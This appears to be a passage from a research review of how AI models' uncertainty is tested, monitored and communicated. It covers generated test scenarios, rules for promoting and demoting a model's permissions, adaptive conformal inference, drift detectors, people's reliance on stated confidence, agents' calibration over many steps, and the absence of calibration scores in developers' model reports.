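Writing thousands of scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to generate them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) divides a written description of the conditions of use into the environment, the system and the system's requirements, then gives these parts to AI agents that propose unusual cases. *Scenario-Adaptive Evaluation of Trustworthy Fine-Tuned Text Models* (Lipianina-Honcharenko, Bykovyy and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models in English and Ukrainian on 2,052 automatically generated scenarios.

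Generated scenarios can be too easy. Du and colleagues compared human translations of test questions with translations by a language model, and accuracy was higher on the model's translations in all 23 comparisons. On a reading test, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% on the model's translations and 94.1% on the human ones. Someone who used only the model's translations would have measured a drop of 1.1 points instead of 4.7. Testers who generate scenarios should therefore compare a sample of them with cases that people wrote or recorded.

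Testers should check whether the scenarios overlap with the training data, because a model may have learned the answers to familiar scenarios. *Towards Foundation Models* (2025) found that such overlap can bias evaluations of geoscience models. A customer often can't check for it without access to the developer's data.

### Situations that nobody listed

Testers can vary only the factors they have thought of. A power grid model could pass every scenario about weather and equipment, then fail when an attacker sends it false sensor readings. Generating more scenarios from the same factors wouldn't reveal this weakness.

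*WM-Cov* (2026) measures which conditions simulated driving scenarios cover instead of counting the scenarios. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) scores scenario generators on six aspects of driving, including road types, the presence of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and regional traffic rules. One generator received only 0.25 out of 1 for traffic rules because its developers had not shown that it could adapt to differences such as driving on the left. Such a score can reveal a gap in the scenarios only if the missing factor is among those scored.

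Live data can include situations that nobody listed in advance. Turing's estimator, which earlier gave a lower bound on a language model's errors, can also estimate the chance that the next case will be of a type not yet seen. Suppose testers sort 2,000 randomly chosen cases from shadow mode into types, and 20 of the cases are the only example of their type. The chance is then about 20 in 2,000, or 1%. Even if the model failed in all such cases, they would add only about one percentage point to its failure rate. The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide cases into types, and it doesn't measure how much damage a failure would do.

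Angell and colleagues used results from known requests to forecast the worst result among new ones. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests with a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If 99.9% of requests are below a certain level, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will be above it. Researchers found the forecasts accurate in a test, but they had randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the known and new sets. Most of the "new" requests were therefore rewordings of known ones, so the test provides little evidence of the forecasts' accuracy in unfamiliar situations.

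The National Academies want a detector for unfamiliar inputs, paired with a safe response such as keeping the last valid output. Testers can check this before deployment by withholding a whole type of situation, such as transformer faults, from development and using it only in the final test. If the model's predicted range widens or the detector responds for several withheld types, the same is more likely, though not guaranteed, to happen in a situation nobody anticipated.

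## How should trust in a model be raised or lowered as evidence arrives?

Adaptive trust assessment needs a rule for what a model may do in a particular domain, given the current evidence about it there. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) describes trust as a policy that lists the permitted actions for each level of evidence. Most published rules give a model little authority at first, expand it slowly and withdraw it quickly. Much less is known about whether these rules work.

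### Promote, hold, demote or requalify

Suppose the grid model from the previous section moves to a second region (the figures are again invented). It starts in shadow mode and can then rise through three levels: advising operators, taking actions that an operator approves, and acting alone within fixed limits. After every 400 forecasts with known outcomes, the operators compare the results with thresholds they set in advance.

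| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The 90% ranges hold the true flow in at least 87% of cases and average no more than 60 MW wide | Promote by one level |
| Coverage is between 84% and 87%, or the ranges are too wide | Hold and collect more outcomes |
| Coverage is below 84% | Demote by one level |
| The model, its data or its use has changed | Requalify by repeating the acceptance tests |

With 400 independent cases, a model whose true coverage is 90% has a 98% chance of reaching the 87% mark, while one whose true coverage is 84% has about a 6% chance. However, 400 consecutive 15-minute forecasts span only about four days, and the weather may have been the same throughout, so the operators should spread the cases over a longer period.

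The gap between 84% and 87% stops trust in the model from rising and falling by chance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests using such a gap, or a waiting period after each change. It also points out that evidence that a model analyzes well is not evidence that it can safely act alone. The paper leaves experiments on staged promotion to future work.

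### The National Academies' tiers

The National Academies suggest three tiers of use, each with its own evidence.

| Use | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Discovery science | Reproducible results and consistency with known physics |
| Regulatory use | Records of data and training decisions, and validated uncertainty estimates |
| Mission-critical control | Guaranteed response times on real equipment, tests of interventions, and documented fail-safe behaviour |

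A model that fails validation under some conditions can stay in use where the evidence for it is still good enough. Elsewhere, the committee would restrict it to advisory or exploratory use until retraining or a physics solver restores its accuracy. Operators could also return it to shadow mode until it requalifies. For now, the committee considers foundation models suitable for exploration and advice, but wants new standards in place before they are used for control, protection or licensing.

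Any change to the data, the model, the controller or the range of operating conditions triggers requalification. Taken literally, this rule would require repeating hundreds of scenarios for each type of condition after every routine update. The customer of a closed model may not know that the provider has changed it. The rule can also miss changes that nobody at the facility made, such as the new tax law in the earlier example.

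*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes trust levels for robots, adds expired evidence, a monitor that has stopped working and an unresolved incident as grounds for demotion. An expiry date is especially useful because it forces a new test even if nobody has noticed a change.

The committee specifies neither numerical limits nor sample sizes for its tiers, and it reports no trial of them.

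### Maturity models

A maturity model scores how thoroughly developers have examined a system. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, use five dimensions with four levels each. On each dimension, a system gets the highest level whose requirements it fully meets. The work comes mainly from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear security laboratory.

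Uncertainty quantification falls under performance. Level 3 requires systematic tests on the user's task and at least one estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires developers to identify the sources of uncertainty and measure how well people perform with the system's help. The score reflects how well developers know the system's performance, so a poor model that has been tested thoroughly can score higher than a good model that has had few tests.

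The researchers demonstrated the scoring on two systems. One was ChatGPT with GPT-4, now long superseded, answering nuclear science questions for a nonproliferation analyst. The other was an ensemble of PhaseNet models, which detect earthquake waves in sensor data.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
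| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

PhaseNet scored higher on performance because the ensemble provided an error margin. It found 80% of the waves, give or take 5 percentage points. ChatGPT did well on general science tests, but the researchers had no systematic results on nuclear questions and no uncertainty estimates for users. They acknowledge that some criteria are subjective, and they did not test whether the scores help users trust a system to the right degree.

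*Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026), also from Sandia, proposes using UQ measurements as evidence for maturity levels. Its provisional scale for robustness runs from informal tests at level 1 to mathematical proof at level 5. Level 4 requires monitoring during use and a statistical guarantee, such as conformal prediction with a stated coverage.

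Their example is a system that detects drones in images. They generate artificial images with different aircraft, terrain and weather, and use an ensemble to find the images the model is most uncertain about. They then generate more images like those, retrain the model and measure its uncertainty again. So far they report only that the model is wrong more often when its uncertainty is high, without giving figures. They have not yet decided what level of uncertainty should trigger an alert, or how to turn high uncertainty "in forested terrain at dusk" into a score.

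One sample requirement is that a model's stated uncertainty stay below 0.3 in specified weather. An overconfident model would meet this easily, so a better requirement would limit the gap between stated uncertainty and actual errors.

### How fast to promote and demote

Maturity scores change only when someone repeats the assessment. Rules for day-to-day use need to respond faster, and several proposals make demotion much easier than promotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least 3, 5 and 8 work cycles before successive promotions. A single critical error, or an error rate above the limit for two cycles in a row, leads to immediate demotion. Any team member can demote the system without formal approval.

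The sample sizes in such rules can be too small to show much. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), which covers AI agents that release software, would let an agent propose actions for approval once it reaches 85% accuracy on 30 recommendations. An agent that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of passing that test. The highest level requires a 95% success rate and no policy violations in 100 deployments, but 100 deployments without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of 3%.

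*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets a model's permissions separately for each skill. To be promoted, a model needs a person's approval, and the share of its outputs that a person had to correct must be below a limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. Demotion is automatic if corrections become too common or the inputs look too unfamiliar. Taken literally, the requirement that the share fall would block a model that needed no corrections from the start, since its share can't fall below zero.

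A low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. In their small trial, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as judge, they tested how to restore quality after a change of topic but did not test the promotion rule.

### Adaptive conformal inference

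The rules so far change what a model may do. Adaptive conformal inference instead changes the width of its ranges after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from split conformal prediction, which sets a range from past errors, and let the allowed error rate vary:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used for case $t$, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The error $e_t$ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it contained it. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss.

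Suppose the allowed miss rate starts at 0.10 and the model misses three times in a row. After the first miss, the rate is 0.055, and the next range is wide enough to have covered 94.5% of past errors. The rate falls to 0.01 after the second miss and -0.035 after the third. When the rate is below zero, the method returns an unlimited range, which can't miss. This happens for the next seven cases, until the hits bring the rate back to zero. In practice, an unlimited range means the system abstains.

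This also explains the method's guarantee. The allowed rate can't fall far below 0, where every range is a hit, or rise far above 1, where every range is empty and therefore a miss. If misses stayed too common or too rare, the rate would have to leave these bounds. After $T$ cases, therefore,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

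With the numbers above, the right-hand side is $19/T$. After 1,000 cases, the share of misses must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%, whatever the data. After 100 cases, the bound is 19 percentage points, which is too loose to be of much use. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments, which makes the ranges steadier but requires almost ten times as many cases for the same bound.

The adaptive method was tested on stock market volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election. The election test ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone to imitate the order in which results arrived. A fixed method's coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's stayed close to 90%. Fixed ranges can also become too cautious. In *Green SARC* (2026), a system that limits the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, bounds fitted to short conversations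 covered 98.8% of long ones instead of the target 90%, so the system rejected work unnecessarily. Adaptive updates brought coverage back to the target.

Adaptive conformal inference can keep a bad model's coverage at 90% by widening its ranges, without making the model more accurate. Coverage alone then doesn't show whether the model should keep its permissions, so operators who use the method should also demote a model when its ranges become too wide to be useful. The method guarantees coverage only on average, so giving unlimited ranges 90% of the time and empty ones the other 10% would satisfy the guarantee.

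### Late and missing outcomes

The update rule must check whether each range contained the outcome before setting the next one. If outcomes arrive late, several more predictions go out before a correction takes effect, and *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that this can make the correction overshoot.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of $\tau$ steps in effect splits the method into $\tau$ separate sequences, each learning from only one case in every $\tau$. In the example above, the bound grows from $19/T$ to $19\tau/T$. With a delay of ten steps, it takes 10,000 cases instead of 1,000 to get within 1.9 points of the target.

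They also simulated sudden changes in a model's errors. Coverage over the latest 100 cases typically took about 100 to 200 steps to recover, partly because it is averaged over those cases. A recovery of 150 steps would take about a day and a half for a grid model with an outcome every 15 minutes, and five months for a model with one outcome a day. Longer delays deepened the drop in coverage but did not consistently prolong it.

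A larger step speeds up recovery but makes the ranges less stable when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), presents a method that adjusts to the size of the change without needing that size in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents one that revises past predictions as new data arrive. In simulations, the 2025 method's coverage stayed near 90% just after a change, when the other methods struggled.

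Some outcomes are never observed. An organization may lack the capacity to follow every prediction until its result is known, a problem studied in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026). When a system passes its uncertain cases to a person, the person's answers provide no evidence about the cases the system handled alone.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, address this by sending randomly chosen cases to a person instead of making a prediction. In a run of $T$ cases, the share sent is $T^{-1/3}$, which comes to about 100 cases in a run of 1,000 and 10,000 in a run of a million. Expected coverage can fall short of the chosen level, but as runs get longer, the possible shortfall shrinks at the same rate as the share of cases sent.

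### Detecting drift

When outcomes are late or absent, engineers can monitor the inputs for early signs of change, or drift, but repeating an ordinary statistical test produces too many false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, and each false alarm could lead to a needless demotion and a new round of acceptance tests.

Newer monitors limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They work like a gambler who bets that the inputs have changed:

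1. Give each new input a score, such as the model's confidence, and find the share $p$ of reference scores that lie below it. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.
2. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by $1 + (p - 0.5)$ after each input. Without a change, this factor averages 1, so the bet is fair.
3. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 100. With fair bets, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%.

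If scores rise so that $p$ is 0.9 each time, the stake grows by 40% per case and reaches 100 after 14 cases. (A practical monitor also bets on falling scores and allows for errors in the reference data.)

The gambler loses money while waiting for a change. After 100 ordinary cases, the stake would typically be down to about 0.01, and the same change would take twice as long to detect. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) reduce this delay by dividing the stake among gamblers who start at different times, so that one of them starts just after the change with its full share. In tests on artificial data and corrupted photographs, their method detected changes that came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary cases two to five times faster than earlier methods did. The researchers also prove that some increase in delay is unavoidable for any method with this kind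 of limit on false alarms.

Some monitors have no proven limit on their false alarm rate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) measures false alarms on 50 data streams with no change and states that the results do not prove a limit. Even with no false alarms in 50 streams, the true rate could be almost 6%.

A monitor that tracks only a model's inputs can raise alarms over harmless changes and miss harmful ones that leave the inputs unchanged. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a monitor of inputs with one that also uses outcomes, and illustrates them with simulated data about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If patients become somewhat younger, the system reweights its old cases and raises no alarm, because it has plenty of data on young patients. If patients become much older than those in the training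 data, it raises an alarm. It also raises one if a new microbe makes children sicker while the mix of patients stays the same. This points to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which only the monitor that uses outcomes can detect.

Delayed outcomes can mislead a monitor if the delay depends on the outcome. For example, customers may report a failure within a day but never report a success. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that one monitor's guarantee holds despite delays, provided the delays are unrelated to the outcomes.

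### Rare, severe errors

Suppose an organization accepts one severe error in 10,000 cases. By the $3/n$ rule from the previous section, it needs about 30,000 cases without such an error to show that a model meets this limit, far more than the 400 in the grid example.

Immediate demotion after a severe error has the opposite problem, because it demotes models that perform as agreed. At 1,000 cases a day, a model exactly at the limit would make such an error about every ten days, so it would rarely stay at its level for long. A single error is still a good reason to stop and investigate, since it may reveal a fault that will recur. But an organization that can't tolerate a severe error every ten days needs a stricter limit, or should not give the model the power to cause one.

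Adaptive conformal inference has a related weakness because it counts every miss equally. An outcome 1 MW outside the forecast range changes the next range as much as one 200 MW outside it. Versions of conformal risk control that update over time can weight errors by severity, but they can adjust to severe errors only after some have occurred.

An organization can use permissions to limit the damage a model can do, restricting it to actions that the organization can undo and that affect few people or machines. It can also count near misses, such as actions that a safety check blocked. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner.

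### Reported field use

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a system of AI agents that repairs network faults at a large cloud provider. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group. The agents have five trust levels:

- level 0: suggest a repair;
- level 1: carry it out after a person approves;
- level 2: carry it out and have a person review it later;
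- level 3: act alone on approved types of fault;
- level 4: revise their own procedures.

Promotion depends on measures such as the success rate and how often people override the agents. If failures of one type become too common, the system automatically demotes the agents for that type only. A rise in failures across all types can return the whole system to level 0. The agents also pass a case to a person when their confidence is low.

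Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, and there were no critical incidents. These results don't show whether the trust rules made the system safer, because he gives neither the thresholds nor the number of promotions and demotions. Other safeguards may also have helped, since the agents had to check how much damage an action could cause and the system could reverse failed repairs. He doesn't report the number of repairs either, so the absence of critical incidents is hard to interpret.

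## How do people and AI agents act on stated uncertainty?

People readily adjust their trust to the confidence a model expresses, but in several experiments this did not make their decisions more accurate. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, tend to become overconfident late in a task. On some tasks, the number of steps taken predicts failure better than the agent's own forecast.

### From confidence to a decision

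Suppose a wrong answer means a loss of 100 and referring a case to an expert means a loss of 5. By the abstention rule in the first section, the system should answer only if its confidence is above 95%. If it states 97% confidence for a group of answers of which 85% are right, it gives them all and loses an average of 15 per case, compared with 5 if it had referred them.

Calibration matters most near the confidence threshold below which a system refers cases, because a small error there can change whether it refers a case. Stating 80% when the true figure is 60% is a larger error, but if the threshold is above 80%, the system refers the case either way.

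The rule also assumes that the expert is always right. If the expert is wrong in 2% of cases, a referral costs 7 on average, and the threshold falls to 93%. If the expert also finds these cases hard and gets 20% of them wrong, a referral costs 25, and the system should answer even at 85% confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that learn when to refer, taking the expert's errors into account. The best cases to refer are those where the expert improves on the model by enough to justify the cost, and these may not be the cases where the model is least certain.

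### What users think a model knows

When a person makes the decision, it depends on how reliable they think the answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far that judgment differs from a model's own confidence. In the study, 301 people saw questions with answers and explanations from three models, all now superseded. They estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's token probabilities. The table gives AUROC for the models' usual explanations.

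| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information that their explanations did not convey. In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and participants were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

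The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants' calibration and AUROC improved in this subset. The result simulates what a system that always matched its wording to its confidence might achieve, since no participant used such a system.

Even in this subset, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They could recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one, and they had no expert to ask.

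A user's sense of which questions are hard is also a poor guide to which ones a model will be uncertain about. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared 30 open models with human survey and test data. The models' uncertainty generally correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions weakened this correlation and worsened calibration.

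### Numbers, words and abstention

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested different introductory phrases in a simulated trivia task. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The figure was 68% for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, so people may treat an answer without a warning as fairly reliable. All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases may be due to chance.

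People also seem to respond more to doubt expressed in the first person than to impersonal doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. Answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." lowered participants' confidence in the system and made them less likely to agree with it. Impersonal wording had less effect.

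Developers can choose phrases to express a model's uncertainty based on how people usually interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to phrases using a meta-analysis of 35 expressions. The meaning assigned to each phrase is an average, so an individual reader may understand it differently.

A number avoids that ambiguity, and the reader can compare it with a threshold. Whether the number helps depends partly on how the system displays it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, of which four were right and four were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each argument for or against the answer, or shading on uncertain words. All participants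 could search the web or follow links before deciding.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Score for each argument | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

No display significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words made people more likely to agree with the model. Scores for each argument made them check less, and the share of answers where they clicked a link fell from 56% to 32%. In every group, participants accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

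The uncertainty estimates may explain part of this result. The researchers did not select answers for the quality of these estimates, which may have been overconfident. The shading used token probabilities, while the other two displays used stated confidence, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the display from that of the estimator.

People can also give a displayed score more weight than it deserves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI system showed high certainty and 5.6 when it showed low certainty. Whether the advice was correct made less difference (5.8 versus 5.7). Explaining the uncertainty or the verdict had no effect on confidence.

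General warnings don't identify which answers to doubt. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested risk warnings with 500 people looking for health information. The warnings lowered trust in language models but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining that confidence.

Abstention takes the decision about whether to use an answer away from the user. This protects people who would ignore a confidence number, but it requires the provider to choose one threshold for everyone. If a referral costs 5, a user who loses 100 from an error needs a threshold of 95%, while one who loses 10 needs only 50%. A 95% threshold for everyone would withhold many answers that the second user could benefit from. A provider could instead abstain only when confidence is too low for any likely use, and show a confidence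 number with all other answers. None of these experiments compares numbers, words and abstention on the same questions.

Most of the evidence also comes from people working outside their own field. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) propose interviewing professional analysts at four US national laboratories who make high-stakes judgements. The analysts would describe how they handle uncertainty now, then comment on model outputs that show it in different formats. When the laboratory published the plan in July 2025, an ethics board was still reviewing it and no interviews had taken place. The laboratory's page for the report still lists the interviews as future work.

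Interviews could show which formats analysts prefer but not which ones improve their decisions, so Dreslin and Baweja suggest a later controlled experiment to test that. They also cite Dhami and colleagues (2025), who found that intelligence analysts responded slightly more to verbal expressions of probability than to visual ones but were inconsistent with every format.

### When a model decides whether to answer

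A developer can let a model decide whether to answer by allowing it to say "I don't know". In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), confidence calculated from token probabilities helped predict when four models would abstain. Adding the models' stated confidence improved the prediction, although stated confidence was less informative than token probabilities about whether the answers were right.

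In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model first answers a question and states its confidence. It then sees its answer again and chooses whether to show it to a fictional user or replace it with "I don't know". Its stated confidence matched this choice more closely than it matched the answer's correctness. When errors have serious consequences, it's therefore safer to apply a threshold to a score that engineers have calibrated on questions with known answers than to let the model decide when to abstain.

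### How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent may take many steps to finish a task, such as searching the web, reading files and running programs. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$. If the agent states 99% confidence at each step, multiplying those figures gives about 82%, so an agent that overstates its confidence by one percentage point per step overstates it by 15 points for the whole task.

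Lin and colleagues found that calibration error grew over chains of four unrelated questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers, and 0.36 to 0.53 when they multiplied the confidence scores to estimate the chance that all four answers were right.

The steps of a real task are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a file at step 3 may use the mistake in every later step, and some tasks are harder than others from start to finish. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes,

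$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 85.5%, compared with 81% if they were independent. Over 20 steps that each succeed 98% of the time, the share of runs without errors can range from 60%, if no two failures fall in the same run, to 98%, if all the failures fall in the same runs.

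Perfect calibration at each step therefore doesn't give the chance of completing the task. The exact formula is

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\lambda_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the chance that step $t$ fails if every earlier step succeeded. Estimating it requires runs that got that far without an error, which become scarcer as tasks get longer. The formula also treats any failed step as fatal, although an agent can sometimes repair a mistake.

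### Predicting failure during a task

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents could predict their own success. At each step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and the chance that the whole task would succeed. The tests used 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps each, and simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps each.

The study compared the agent's forecast with two simpler estimates. The first is the product of the agent's confidence in each of its actions so far. The second comes from a small statistical model whose only input is the number of steps the agent has taken. In the table, the gap is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The last three columns give AUROC.

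| Task and model | Success rate | Gap, early steps | Gap, late steps | Agent's forecast | Product of confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | -10 | +29 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | -12 | +42 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30 | +83 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On ALFWorld, the step number predicted failure best because successful runs usually finished early, so an agent still working at step 40 was likely to fail. The Llama agent's forecast of success was misleading because it tended to be higher in runs that failed.

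Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, answered 72% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but was overconfident throughout, by about 25 points at early steps and 61 at late ones, though the late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. Here, the step number had no predictive value, and the forecast and the product of confidences both ranked runs better. The best signal varied with the model and the task, but all four agents were overconfident late in a run.

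Agents often correct their errors too late for the run to succeed. On ALFWorld, the first error came about 35% of the way through a run for Qwen and 20% for Llama. At that step, both stated about 85% confidence in the wrong action. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later recovered the lost progress, according to a program that calculates the remaining steps. But no more than 10% of the runs with an error succeeded, because the agents had used up too many of their 50 steps.

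The ALFWorld runs also show that steps depend on each other. For Qwen, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of no errors, but the actual figure was 62%.

### How far single-answer methods carry over

Recalibration carries over only partly to agents' forecasts. On HotpotQA, a correction fitted to forecasts from all steps together reduced ECE from 0.13 to 0.03, but it hardly changed the overconfidence at late steps. It fixed the average by adjusting the early forecasts. For the Llama agent on ALFWorld, a similar correction brought ECE below 0.001 by making nearly every forecast about 11%, which left AUROC at 0.50, no better than chance.

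Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap separately for early and late steps, along with AUROC and a proper score, and comparing any estimator with the step number. The comparison must not use the run's final length, which is unknown until the agent finishes.

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation for agents that take many steps. Ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations. Rerunning a whole task may be impossible if the agent has already sent a message or deleted a file. It's also harder to judge whether two actions are equivalent than whether two sentences mean the same thing.

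Conformal prediction can still guide a single decision. KnowNo, a robot planner that Lin and colleagues describe, uses it to produce a set of plausible actions. The robot acts if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several. But the guarantee weakens quickly over a task with many steps. If each of 20 steps has at most a 5% chance of error, and nothing is known about how the errors are related, the upper limit on the chance of at least one error is 100%.

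These experiments tested only signals that an agent produces in a single run. They left out estimators designed for whole tasks, such as Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which fits a simple model to features of the entire run and might have done better. The evidence on long tasks also comes from one simulated environment and two fairly small models.

### Choosing a response

Lin and colleagues classify 120 papers by the source of uncertainty, the method and the stage of the task. They distinguish five sources of uncertainty, which call for different responses.

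| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity or randomness | An instruction has two meanings | Ask the user |
| Missing knowledge | The model's information is out of date | Look it up or refer the case |
| Tools and surroundings | Search results contradict each other | Repeat the search or check another source |
| Accumulated errors | An early misreading affects later steps | Go back and make a new plan |
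| Other agents | Several agents make the same mistake | Give less weight to their agreement |

A single confidence score isn't enough to determine which of these responses fits, or whether any would help. Suppose two runs each have a 30% chance of failing, and we count a failure as a loss of 100 and a question to the user as a loss of 5. In the first run, the agent is unsure which file to open, and asking would cut the risk to 5%. That reduces the expected loss from failure by 25, so the question is worth asking. In the second, the agent has already sent an email that may have gone to the wrong person. Asking can't undo that, so a question would only add to the loss.

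## Which developers report calibration, and who requires it?

A 2026 review of nine model families found no calibration scores in the long reports that leading AI developers publish on their models. Independent testers measure how often a model guesses when it could abstain, which is different from calibration. The main EU and US texts on AI testing call for evidence of accuracy but don't require anyone to publish a calibration score for a foundation model.

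### Nine model families without a calibration score

Developers usually release a model with a technical report or a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked for calibration results in the public documents for nine models from seven developers: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The documents for each model report dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none report calibration. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results, which showed calibration getting worse after reinforcement learning.

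Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say their review is an illustration, not a complete survey, and may have missed isolated cases. A developer may also measure calibration without publishing the result.

The review predates the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on hallucinations, whose only subsection covers performance in cases that users flagged. None of the headings on health, hallucinations, alignment or monitorability mentions calibration. A calibration figure could still appear under any of them, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI has not resumed reporting calibration as it did for GPT-4.

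### A calibration column for every benchmark

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that the major leaderboards add a column for it. They also want reviewers of research papers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method, comparable to leaving out basic training settings.

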